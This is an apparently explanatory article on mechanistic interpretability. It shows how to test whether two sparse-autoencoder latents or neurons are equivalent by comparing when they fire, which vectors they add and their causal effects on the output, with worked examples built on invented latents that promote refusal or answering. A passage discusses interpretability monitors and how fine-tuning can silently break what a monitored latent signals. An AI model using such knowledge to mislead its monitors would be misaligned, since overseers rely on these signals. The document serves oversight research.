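# Components that fire together but act differently: testing whether two parts of a language model are equivalent

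## What a component reads and what it writes

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. Researchers in this field examine the numbers inside the network, while ordinary testing looks only at inputs and outputs. Much of their work is comparing parts of networks. A researcher may have found a unit in one language model that resembles a unit in another, or may want to know whether a unit she labelled last month is still there after further training. The usual evidence for a match is that both parts become active on the same texts. But two parts that activate on the same texts can push the output in opposite directions, so showing that they are equivalent also requires comparing their effects on the output.

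### A running sum of vectors

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score as a candidate for the next one. At each position in the text the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers whose length runs from some hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for the token at that position. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream. After layer $L$ it is

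$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( a_k + m_k \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ is what the attention part of layer $k$ adds, and $m_k$ is what its multilayer perceptron (MLP, or feed-forward layer) adds. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text; the MLP works on each position by itself.

The stream does no processing of its own. In Elhage and colleagues' terms, a layer "reads" from the stream by projecting it onto certain directions and "writes" to it by adding a vector. What a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them adds its negative. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), this is close to multiplying everything by a constant for a fixed input, so what a layer reads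 is still roughly a sum, with its terms reweighted.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream $h$ by an "unembedding" matrix to get the logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If $u_t$ is the part of the matrix that belongs to token $t$, the logit of $t$ is the dot product $u_t \cdot h$. A component that adds the vector $d$ with strength $z$ therefore shifts that logit directly by about $z\,(u_t \cdot d)$.

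The added vector also has indirect effects, because later layers read it and respond to it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes additions that change a position's query in the next attention layer, or how much later positions attend to that position. Such an addition can have a precise effect without directly promoting any recognisable token.

### Neurons

The smallest natural unit of an MLP is the neuron. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the output of an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

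$$m(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i + b$$

The input $x$ comes from the residual stream, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Neuron $i$ is active when $x$ points along its "key" $k_i$, and it then adds its "value" $v_i$, scaled by how active it is. The key is part of the neuron's read side, meaning whatever makes a component fire. The value is part of its write side, meaning the vector a component adds when it fires and the change this causes downstream.

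The formula doesn't tie $k_i$ to $v_i$. They are rows of two separate matrices, and any relation between them comes from training. Geva and colleagues tested for one such relation in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they took the passage that activated it most and compared the next token in that passage with the token that the neuron's value vector promoted most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to about 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.0004 per cent for a random guess. The test is strict because only the top token counts, and it may be unfair to the lower layers, which may not use the same coordinates as the output. But even in the layers where the comparison works best, guessing a neuron's top output token from the passage that activates it most would nearly always give the wrong answer.

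*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives a clearer example of neurons that read alike but write differently. Recent models such as Llama and Gemma use gated neurons, which have two reading vectors and one output vector. The paper compares these vectors in 12 models. Some neurons, called enrichment neurons, detect a direction in the stream and add more of it. Depletion neurons detect a direction and subtract it. Suppose an enrichment neuron and a depletion neuron both respond when the stream leans towards "review" as the next word. The first strengthens that prediction and the second weakens it, but a list of the texts that activate them might not show this difference. Enrichment dominates in the early and middle layers of all 12 models, while the later layers tend towards depletion. The classification uses only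 the weights, so it shows whether a neuron strengthens or weakens a direction but not how much the final output depends on that neuron.

The weights of an attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer, divide in a similar way. One set determines which positions the head takes information from, and another determines what it copies and how it writes the copy into the stream.

### Latents of a sparse autoencoder

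Single neurons are awkward objects to label, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, still a hypothesis, is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions and so let the concepts share neurons. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate them again. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It has an encoder and a decoder:

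$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the model's activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, in which nearly all entries are zero. The function $\sigma$ produces the zeros, for example by setting every value below a threshold to zero or by keeping only the few largest. The decoder then uses $z$ to build $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Training rewards an accurate approximation and, in the usual design, penalises having many nonzero entries in $z$.

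Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines a latent as a pair consisting of an activation function, which gives $z_j$ for any input, and a decoder direction $d_j$. (Many papers call latents "features", but Suvorikova and colleagues reserve that word for the property of the model that a latent may capture.) The two have separate weights. The encoder's weights and the function $\sigma$ determine whether latent $j$ fires on a given text and how strongly, while the decoder direction determines what the latent contributes when it fires, which is $z_j d_j$. Replacing $d_j$ with a different vector and leaving the encoder unchanged would give a latent that fires on exactly the same texts but adds something else.

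A component can also write in the right direction but fail to respond to the right input. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of sparse autoencoders, describes latents whose decoder direction is correct for a concept but which almost never fire for it, because other latents outcompete them in the encoder.

Latents belong to the autoencoder, not to the model. The model's own neurons and heads produce $x$, and the autoencoder then divides $x$ into pieces and assigns one piece to each latent. Saying that a latent "writes" $z_j d_j$ means that this piece is present in the stream and that later layers can read it. We can't tell from the autoencoder alone whether those layers use it.

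### Two latents for medical advice

Suppose that an autoencoder for a chat model has two latents, A and B, which fire at the end of requests for medical advice. Both respond to a question about the right dose of a painkiller for a toddler, and both respond to a question about a changing mole, each time with strength 4. Their decoder directions differ. A's direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the unembedding vector for "Sorry", the first word of a typical refusal, and of −0.25 with the one for "You", the first word of a typical answer. For B the two numbers are the other way round. Leaving later layers aside, the effects on the logits are these:

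| Latent | Strength | Change in "Sorry" | Change in "You" | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| B | 4 | −1 | +2 | −3 |

The softmax makes the odds between two tokens depend exponentially on the difference between their logits, so shifting that difference by 3 multiplies the odds by about 20. A multiplies the odds of the refusal over the answer by about 20, and B divides them by the same factor. When both are active, their effects cancel.

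The standard way to interpret a latent is to look at a dashboard of the texts on which it fires most strongly, often with a one-line description that another language model has written from those texts. All of this comes from $z$, so the dashboard would show the same texts, strengths and description for A and B, perhaps "requests for medical advice". The description would be correct for both, but it would leave out that one makes refusal more likely and the other makes an answer more likely.

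A and B are invented, but real components can also have effects that don match their triggers. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation, though the texts that trigger it have no simple description. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) compare two latents from Gemma 2. The first fires on the word "primary". When they amplified it moderately, the concept did not appear in the text, and when they amplified it strongly, the model kept repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The second latent has a direction that favours "hair", but "hair" was not among the tokens that activated it most. When they amplified it to the right degree, the model produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

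Liu and Deng came closer to a controlled comparison. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they picked latents whose decoder directions pointed clearly at a group of related tokens. They paired each with a latent from the same layer that had a matched norm and fired at the same position, but whose direction pointed at no such group. They then removed each latent in turn and measured how far the logit moved for the token that the first latent promoted most. The median shift was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the first latent, depending on the layer, and between 0.02 and 0.13 for its partner. Some difference was expected because the token was chosen to suit the first latent. The pairs were also matched at only one position in one prompt, which is a much weaker test than matching across a whole collection of texts. Still, the results are strong evidence that simultaneous firing reveals little about how much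 each latent affects a particular token's logit.

### Four operations

Removing a component in this way is called ablation. To ablate a latent, researchers subtract $z_j d_j$ from the residual stream and run the rest of the model. For other components, they often replace the activation with zero or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for most activations.

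Patching replaces an activation with one saved from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves an activation, such as the output of one MLP. She then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt with the saved output in place of the original and compares the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from the unpatched run. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a change in the logits suggests that the MLP deals with the landmark. Ablation is less specific because it disturbs all the information the component was carrying, including the fact that the sentence is in English.

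Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to the activations $h$ while the model runs, giving $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Another way to steer with a latent is to fix its activation at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this and add back the part of the input $x$ that the autoencoder did not reproduce, so that the edit changes only that latent.

Model diffing compares the insides of two models, usually one model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. *Diff Mining* (2026) presents it as a tool for auditors who want to know what fine-tuning changed and may not know which prompts would reveal it. Some diffing methods use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns from both models at once.

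### From "fires alike" to "acts alike"

It is easy to mistake a description of what triggers a component for a description of its effects, most commonly when reusing labels. Training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so researchers often borrow one. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied three chat models and, for two of them, used autoencoders that others had trained on the base model, the version before chat training. The encoder and decoder directions stay the same, but chat training changes the model, including the layers after the autoencoder. A label based on the texts that most activated a latent in the base model may still describe when the latent fires, even if the same decoder direction now leads to a different output.

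The same problem arises when someone claims that fine-tuning left a mechanism intact. Suppose a company fine-tunes the chat model on medical dialogues, and latent A still fires on the same requests with the same strength. If the later layers no longer turn A's contribution into a refusal, the model will stop refusing even though A's activations are unchanged. Checking behaviour alone is not enough either. Barez and colleagues note that the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists, so a model may go on refusing through other components after A no longer contributes.

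Which side matters for a monitor depends on how it is used. A team that watches latent A to count medical requests needs only the read side, and if A still fires on the right texts, that is good evidence that the count is still sound. A team that treats A's firing as a sign that the model is about to refuse also depends on the write side, and would have to ablate or steer A in the fine-tuned model to find out whether the sign still holds. Suvorikova and colleagues give separate similarity measures for activations, decoder directions and effects on the output, and prove that two latents can have perfectly matching activations but decoder directions at right angles.

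## Decide which kind of sameness the claim needs

Someone who calls two latents "the same" may mean that they fire on the same inputs, that they add the same vector, or that removing either one changes the output in the same way. Suvorikova and colleagues define a measure for each meaning and work out how the three measures are related.

Let $a(x)$ be the model's activation on input $x$ at the layer used to train the autoencoders. As before, latent $j$ contributes $z_j(x)\, d_j$, but now $z_j(x)$ is never negative and $d_j$ has length 1. (If training produced a longer vector, dividing it by its length and multiplying $z_j(x)$ by that length leaves the contribution unchanged.) The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over a chosen collection of inputs.

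### Three measures

The decoder cosine compares the vectors that two latents add:

$$s_{\mathrm{dec}}(j,k) = d_j \cdot d_k$$

The cosine similarity between two latents' directions is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The calculation doesn't use any text. Both latents must come from the same layer of the same model, because otherwise their coordinates don't correspond.

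Co-activation compares when the latents fire, and how strongly:

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}$$

This is also a cosine, between two lists with one entry per input. It is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if the strength of one is always the same multiple of the strength of the other. It can't be negative, because activations can't be. Unlike Pearson correlation, it is uncentred, meaning it doesn't subtract each latent's average activation first.

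Causal similarity compares effects. Let $F$ be the rest of the model, from the chosen layer to an output such as the logits. The effect vector of latent $j$ on input $x$ is the change in the output when the latent's contribution is missing, and causal similarity is the normalised inner product of two such vectors:

$$e_j(x) = F\big(a(x) - z_j(x)\,d_j\big) - F\big(a(x)\big), \qquad s_{\mathrm{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|e_j\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|e_k\|^2}}$$

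Causal similarity depends on which output $F$ stands for. For the invented latents A and B, removing A lowers the logit of "Sorry" by 2 and raises that of "You" by 1, while removing B raises "Sorry" by 1 and lowers "You" by 2. If $F$ consists of these two logits, the effect vectors are (−2, 1) and (1, −2), and the causal similarity is −0.8. If $F$ is the "Sorry" logit minus the "You" logit, the effects are −3 and +3, and the causal similarity is −1. The two values differ because adding the same amount to every logit changes the inner product but not the probabilities. Subtracting the mean change from each effect vector removes this common shift, so the two-logit version also gives −1.

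But if we reduce the output to a single gap, two latents that both widen it would score as a perfect match even if one of them also changed the logits of a thousand other tokens.

High co-activation is enough for the team that only counts medical requests. A claim that two latents both push towards refusal is only about the direction of their effects, and it can be true of latents that never fire together. The most demanding claim is that one latent could replace another, so that removing either has the same consequences. This requires high causal similarity and, because all three measures ignore size, a separate check that the effects are about the same size.

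### Direction and firing can come apart completely

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that neither decoder cosine nor co-activation limits the other, using two small examples in which the latents reconstruct the activation perfectly.

In the example with matching directions, the activation is always $a = zg$, where $g$ is a fixed unit vector and the strength $z$ varies. Both latents have decoder direction $g$. Latent $j$ fires with strength $z$ when $z \le 2$, and latent $k$ fires with strength $z$ when $z > 2$. Exactly one of them is active on any input, and it reconstructs all of $a$. The decoder cosine is 1 and the co-activation is 0.

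In the example with matching activations, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are unit vectors at right angles, and $a = z(g_1 + g_2)$. Latent $j$ adds $zg_1$ and latent $k$ adds $zg_2$. They always fire together with equal strength, so their co-activation is 1, but their decoder cosine is 0.

These examples show what is possible, but not what training tends to produce. An ordinary ReLU encoder couldn't produce the $j$ of the matching-direction example, whose activation rises with $z$ and then drops to zero. In practice the two measures often go together. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared latents from two GPT-2 autoencoders and reports that, for decoder cosines above 0.5, one measure accounts for 87 per cent of the variance in the other. That is reassuring for researchers who match latents by direction and hope that the activations agree, but less so for those who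 match by activation, because the statistic excludes pairs that fire together but have a decoder cosine near 0.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) examines what may be a real example of latents that share a direction but not their inputs. The two latents, from a small open language model called Pythia-160M, may divide one function between them. The experimenters chose prompts on which neither latent was active at the last position, added each decoder direction there, and ran the rest of the model. On average, the two directions scored 0.472 higher than matched control directions on the paper's measure of effect (95 per cent interval 0.347 to 0.597). An average can't show that both directions contributed equally, but the method tests the write side without relying on when the latents fire.

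### Why co-activation caps causal similarity

Causal similarity combines the two sides, and the combination is exact in one simple case, where the rest of the model is linear apart from a constant, so that $F(a) = Ja + b$. The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, has one row for each token. Each row records how much that token's logit changes for a small change in each coordinate of the activation. With no later layers and no normalisation, $J$ would be the unembedding matrix.

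Removing latent $j$ changes the output by

$$e_j = J(a - z_j d_j) + b - (Ja + b) = -z_j\, J d_j$$

so the effect always points along $Jd_j$, and only its length varies with the input. For two latents the minus signs cancel, and the inner product of their effects is

$$e_j \cdot e_k = z_j z_k\, (Jd_j \cdot Jd_k)$$

The part in brackets is the same for every input, so it comes outside the average:

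$$\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k] = \mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]\,(Jd_j \cdot Jd_k), \qquad \mathbb{E}\|e_j\|^2 = \mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\|Jd_j\|^2$$

Putting these into the definition of causal similarity, and assuming that neither $Jd_j$ nor $Jd_k$ is zero, gives

$$s_{\mathrm{caus}}(j,k) = \rho(j,k) \cdot \cos(Jd_j,\, Jd_k)$$

The co-activation depends on when the latents fire, and the cosine depends on how the later layers transform their directions. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the size of the causal similarity can't exceed the co-activation. Two latents with a co-activation of 0.3 have a causal similarity of at most 0.3, while a co-activation of 0.95 allows anything from −0.95 to 0.95. In the linear case, then, a read-side match is necessary but not sufficient for two latents to have the same effects on the same inputs.

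Causal similarity can be low because the latents push the output in different directions, or because they push it in the same direction on different inputs. The product alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so it helps to report both factors.

The formula uses the angle between the directions after $J$ has transformed them, not the decoder cosine, and $J$ can change that angle a great deal. Using the unembedding matrix for every layer doesn't solve this problem. *FishBack* (2026) compared two ways of accounting for the output when choosing a steering direction at an earlier layer. One carried a measure of distance back from the output through the Jacobian, and the other applied the output-layer measure unchanged at the earlier layer. Carrying the measure back caused less unwanted change in the output in every comparison, across three models and ten layers, although the difference on Llama-3-8B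 was not statistically significant.

Size needs a separate check. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, includes it in a study of vision encoders, networks that turn images into vectors. Li trained several autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points, matched their latents by decoder cosine, and compared what each matched pair contributed to the layer. The measure is the squared difference between the two contributions, divided by the squared size of the original one:

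$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the co-activation, and $r$ is the overall activation strength of the matched latent divided by that of the original. Li counts an error of up to 0.25 as a match. This threshold is strict, because even when $c$ and $\rho$ are both 0.9, the error is at least 0.34 for any value of $r$. Li also made altered copies of the autoencoders that kept every decoder direction but paired it with another latent's encoder weights. All 640 pairs tested had a decoder cosine of 1, but removing the altered latent never reproduced the effect of removing the original.

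### Three pairs that fire identically

Suppose two latents always fire together with equal strength, so their co-activation is 1 and their causal similarity equals $\cos(Jd_j, Jd_k)$. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the activation have two coordinates and the output be one number, the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "You". The Jacobian is then a single row of two numbers.

| Case | $d_j$ | $d_k$ | $J$ | $Jd_j$ | $Jd_k$ | Decoder cosine | Causal similarity |
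|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (b) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| (c) | (0.98, 0.17) | (0.98, −0.17) | (0, 1) | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0.94 | −1 |

In case (a), the later layers respond to the difference between the coordinates. One latent pushes the model towards refusing, and the other pushes it equally hard towards answering.

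In case (b), the latents have the same activations and directions as in case (a), but the later layers respond to the sum of the coordinates, so both latents push towards refusal. The autoencoder is the same in both cases, so no dashboard or comparison of decoder directions could reveal which one applies. A decoder cosine of 0 is therefore not evidence that two latents do different things.

In case (c), the decoder directions are 20 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.94 that most researchers would accept as a match. Each direction is the sum of a large part that both latents share and a small part that differs between them. The later layers do not respond to the shared part, and the small parts point in opposite directions. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that this can happen at any small angle, so a decoder cosine below 1 cannot rule it out.

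However, case (c) arises only if the later layers are entirely unaffected by the shared part, even though it makes up 97 per cent of each direction's squared length. The remaining effect is also small, about a sixth of what a latent pointing fully along the second coordinate would have.

Li's results suggest that such reversals are rare, at least in vision encoders. The pair in case (c) would pass as a match with a layer error of 0.12, but its output error would be 4. In each of Li's three settings, the layer error wrongly predicted whether the output effects would match for only 23 to 34 of 2,560 matched pairs. Li took eight pairs with consistent disagreements and tested them again on new images, where one still disagreed. Its error was 0.178 at the layer and 0.451 at the output, which is a real mismatch but far from a reversal. Two of the settings used layer 11 of 12, which leaves little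 later computation that could change the effects. At layer 6, the layer error ranked pairs less accurately (a rank correlation of 0.86, against 0.98 in the other two settings), though the autoencoders there also had many more active latents.

### Pearson correlation doesn't give the same cap

Many studies report Pearson correlation, which subtracts each latent's mean activation before comparing. Removing a latent takes away its whole contribution, including the mean, so the cap on causal similarity doesn't apply to Pearson correlation.

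Pearson correlation does not cap causal similarity. Suppose latent $j$ fires with strengths 3 and 1 on two inputs, and latent $k$ with strengths 1 and 3. Their Pearson correlation is −1, because one goes up when the other goes down, but their co-activation is 0.6. If $J$ maps both directions to the same effect, their causal similarity is also 0.6, well above the correlation. The absolute value of the correlation is not a cap either. With the same $J$, if both latents fire on every input at a strength of either 9 or 11, independently of each other, the Pearson correlation is 0 and the causal similarity is 0.99.

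Uncentred co-activation is the right measure for zero-ablation, but mean-ablation requires Pearson correlation. Replacing each activation with its mean $\mu_j$ instead of zero changes the effect in the linear case to $-(z_j - \mu_j)\,Jd_j$. Repeating the derivation then gives the Pearson correlation times the same cosine, so the absolute value of that correlation becomes the cap.

For latents that fire on one token in a thousand, the means are close to zero, so the choice between co-activation and Pearson correlation hardly matters. It matters more for latents that are often active. In small autoencoders with a quarter of their latents active at a time, Suvorikova and colleagues found that the best one-to-one matching by co-activation averaged 0.57, while the best by Pearson correlation averaged 0.48.

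### When the later layers are not linear

A real model contains attention, activation functions and normalisation, so its Jacobian changes with the input. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in Gemma-2-2B by removing the same latent in many contexts and comparing the directions of the resulting logit changes. Removing a latent always subtracts the same direction at its own layer, so any variation in direction at the output must come from later layers. Of 10,632 latents with enough data, all selected for their role in facts about cities and countries, only 25 had effects pointing in one consistent direction. The criteria were strict, and more than half of the latents fitted none of the paper's categories, so 25 is a count of clear cases, not an estimate of how many latents are roughly stable. Even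 so, the result makes it hard to defend the assumption that the Jacobian is constant across varied contexts.

Some latents can hardly avoid having different effects in different prompts. Hoang and colleagues point out that if a latent helps the model copy a word from earlier in the text, it has to raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and of "car" in another.

If $J$ varies but each effect is still approximately linear, plain co-activation no longer caps causal similarity. Suppose that three kinds of input are equally common. On one kind, both latents fire with strength 1. On another, only $j$ fires, with strength 3, and on the remaining kind, only $k$ fires, with strength 3. The co-activation is 0.1. But if the later layers respond to the latents only where both fire, and produce the same effect from each, the causal similarity is 1. Suvorikova and colleagues replace the old cap with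 a co-activation that weights each input by how strongly the later layers respond to the two directions:

$$|s_{\mathrm{caus}}| \le \rho_J = \frac{N_{jk}}{\sqrt{N_{jj}N_{kk}}}, \qquad N_{jk} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|J(x)d_j\|\;\|J(x)d_k\|\;z_j(x)\,z_k(x)\,\big]$$

Computing this requires the Jacobian, so activations alone are no longer enough. For any $F$, latents that never fire together still have a causal similarity of 0, because at least one of their effects is zero on every input.

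A varying Jacobian also makes the average harder to interpret. Two latents with identical activations might have the same effect for half of the inputs and opposite effects for the other half, which would give a causal similarity of 0. Comparing the effects input by input would reveal this pattern, which the average hides.

The formulas with $J$ are also only first-order approximations. They use the slope of $F$ at the starting point, while an actual ablation moves the activation by a finite distance. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the resulting error in causal similarity by

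$$\frac{2R_j}{E_j} + \frac{2R_k}{E_k}, \qquad R_j = \tfrac{1}{2}H\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^4]}$$

where $E_j$ is the root-mean-square size of the latent's true effect and $H$ is an upper limit on the curvature of $F$. The limit has to hold along the whole path from the original activation to the ablated one. They show why with the function $F(t) = t + Kt^3$, which has no curvature at $t = 0$. Take $K = -3$ and a latent that contributes 1 in the positive direction. The slope predicts that removing it will change the output by −1, but the true change is $F(-1) - F(0) = +2$. A latent with the same direction and a tenth of the strength changes the output by about −0.1. These two latents would have a decoder cosine of 1 and a co-activation of 1, yet their causal similarity would be −1.

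Errors of this kind occur in language models. Attribution patching is a common shortcut that uses the slope to estimate what patching a component would do. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that its errors come mainly from how the later network responds, not from the component itself, and can be large enough to change the sign of an estimate. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing normalisation from GPT-2 Small made attribution patching no more accurate, even though normalisation seems an obvious source of error. A few components can also account for most of the error, as in a GPT-2 test in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), where four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total. A first-order formula may therefore work for most pairs and fail badly for a few, which is a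 good reason to run exact ablations on any pair that an important conclusion depends on.

### Extending the formula to two models

Suvorikova and colleagues compare autoencoders trained on a single model. The extension to two models is not in their paper, but it follows from the same steps. Let latent $j$ belong to model A and latent $k$ to model B, and let both models process the same texts and give scores to the same vocabulary. If both are linear after the chosen layers, with Jacobians $J_A$ and $J_B$, the effects are $-z_j J_A d_j$ and $-z_k J_B d_k$. Both are lists of logit changes for the same tokens, so their inner product makes sense even if the models have different widths. Averaging and normalising as before gives

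$$s_{\mathrm{caus}}(j,k) = \rho(j,k)\cdot\cos(J_A d_j,\; J_B d_k)$$

Under these conditions, co-activation is still an upper bound on causal similarity. If the Jacobians vary, the bound again requires weights, now using $\|J_A(x)d_j\|$ and $\|J_B(x)d_k\|$ instead of the norms from a single model.

A decoder cosine between unrelated models has no fixed meaning, because each model has its own coordinates. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) shows that changing the coordinates at a layer and adjusting the later layers to compensate leaves what the model computes unchanged. The Jacobian $J$ and the decoder directions $d$ both change, but their product $Jd$ stays the same. The vectors $J_A d_j$ and $J_B d_k$ can therefore be compared across unrelated models.

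If the models split text into tokens differently, a common vocabulary has to be built. Murphy and Brostow compare only words that are single tokens in all the language-model families they study, which leaves 13,369 of the 40,000 most frequent English words. They also average the Jacobian over many contexts to get the constant matrix that the formula needs. This average can misrepresent a latent's effect on a particular input, especially if the latent's effects vary as much as those that Hoang and colleagues measured. Measuring co-activation also requires matching the two models' activations to the same places in the text.

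The extension matters most for a model before and after fine-tuning. Within one model, two latents with equal activations and equal decoder directions must have equal effects, because removing either one is the same operation. Between two models, the effects can differ because the later layers can differ. In the earlier example of the fine-tuned chat model, latent A fires exactly as it did before fine-tuning. If an auditor uses the same decoder direction for both versions, the co-activation and the decoder cosine are both 1. Before fine-tuning, the later layers turn each unit of A into a change of +0.5 for "Sorry" and −0.25 for "You". Afterwards, they turn it into −0.25 and +0.5. A now pushes the model towards answering instead of refusing, and the causal similarity is −0.8.

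The later layers might instead keep the direction of the effect but shrink it to a tenth of its size. The causal similarity would then be 1, but removing the latent would barely change the output. An error like Li's, applied to the effect vectors, detects the difference. If $r$ is now the ratio of effect sizes, the error is $1 + r^2 - 2r\,s_{\mathrm{caus}} = 0.81$, far above the 0.25 that Li accepts.

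## Match components by when they fire

Comparing when two components fire is usually the first test of whether they are equivalent, because it only requires running both models on some text. It can also rule pairs out, since co-activation limits causal similarity in the linear case. Which components are matched depends on how researchers choose the text, line up the tokens, calculate the correlation, pair up the components and set the threshold.

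### From text to a correlation

The text sample has to be large enough for rare components to fire many times. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared latents from different models on 10,000 to 30,000 tokens. A latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens would fire about three times in the largest of these samples. If two latents each fire only once in a sample, on the same token, their co-activation is perfect even if they respond to different things in other text. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) used about 10 million tokens for each pair of language models.

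Lan and colleagues compared only models with the same tokenizer, so every token in one model had a counterpart in the other. When the tokenizers differ, researchers have to match stretches of text instead. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), which trains one autoencoder for four models at once, extends a method from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). The algorithm reads the models' token sequences in parallel, adding a token to whichever side has the shorter text until all sides spell the same thing. If one model splits "painkiller" into "pain" and "killer" and another has a single token for it, the stretch ends after "killer". The comparison uses only the activation at the last token of each stretch, so a component that fires on "pain" but not on "killer" would look inactive there.

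The calculation has to include positions where only one component fires. If two latents each fire 100 times with strength 1, but only ten of those firings coincide, their co-activation is 0.1 over all positions and 1 over the ten positions where both fire.

### Choosing partners

Suppose that latents P1 and P2 come from one autoencoder and Q1 and Q2 from another, with these co-activations:

| | Q1 | Q2 |
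|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| P2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Nearest-neighbour matching gives each latent its best partner, so P1 and P2 both get Q1. No one-to-one assignment can have a higher average score. Mutual nearest-neighbour matching favours reliable pairs over coverage, keeping a pair only if each latent is the other's best partner. Here it matches P1 with Q1 and leaves the other two latents unmatched.

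The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total. It pairs P1 with Q2 and P2 with Q1, for a total of 1.65, because the alternative totals only 1.00. Because it maximises the total across all pairs, it can give a latent a worse partner than the best one available. If both dictionaries have the same number of latents, it also pairs every latent, including those with no real counterpart. In the small autoencoders of Suvorikova and colleagues, switching from the Hungarian algorithm to nearest neighbours raised the average co-activation from 0.57 to about 0.625.

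Optimal transport allows partial matches. Suvorikova and colleagues give each latent a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's activation energy:

$$a_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]}{\sum_l \mathbb{E}[z_l^2]}$$

The latents of the other dictionary have weights $b_k$, defined in the same way. A transport plan $P$ says how much of latent $j$'s weight goes to latent $k$. Its rows must add up to the $a_j$ and its columns to the $b_k$. The algorithm chooses the plan that minimises

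$$\sum_{j,k} 2\,\big(1-\rho(j,k)\big)\,P_{jk} \;+\; \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,a\otimes b)$$

The first term is the transport cost, which is high when weight moves between latents that rarely fire together. The second term penalises concentrated plans, so a larger $\varepsilon$ spreads each latent's weight over more partners. With equal weights, dictionaries of equal size and no second term, the method reduces to Hungarian matching.

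Energy weights favour latents that fire strongly or often. The choice of $\varepsilon$ matters too, as Suvorikova and colleagues showed by comparing autoencoders with themselves. At $\varepsilon = 0.10$, almost all the weight stayed on the identical latent for the model TinyStories-1M, but only 28 to 29 per cent did for Pythia-160M. A latent whose weight is spread over many partners may therefore still have a perfect counterpart, and the self-comparison is needed to tell whether it does.

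### A threshold that allows for luck

Each proposed match is the best of thousands of candidates, so some will have high correlations by chance. A suitable null distribution comes from repeating the entire search on data that contain no real matches, for instance by pairing one model's activations with the other model's activations on different text. The threshold could then be the score that only 1 per cent of the best matches in this null search exceed. Correlations between randomly chosen pairs would set the threshold too low, because those pairs are not the best of thousands.

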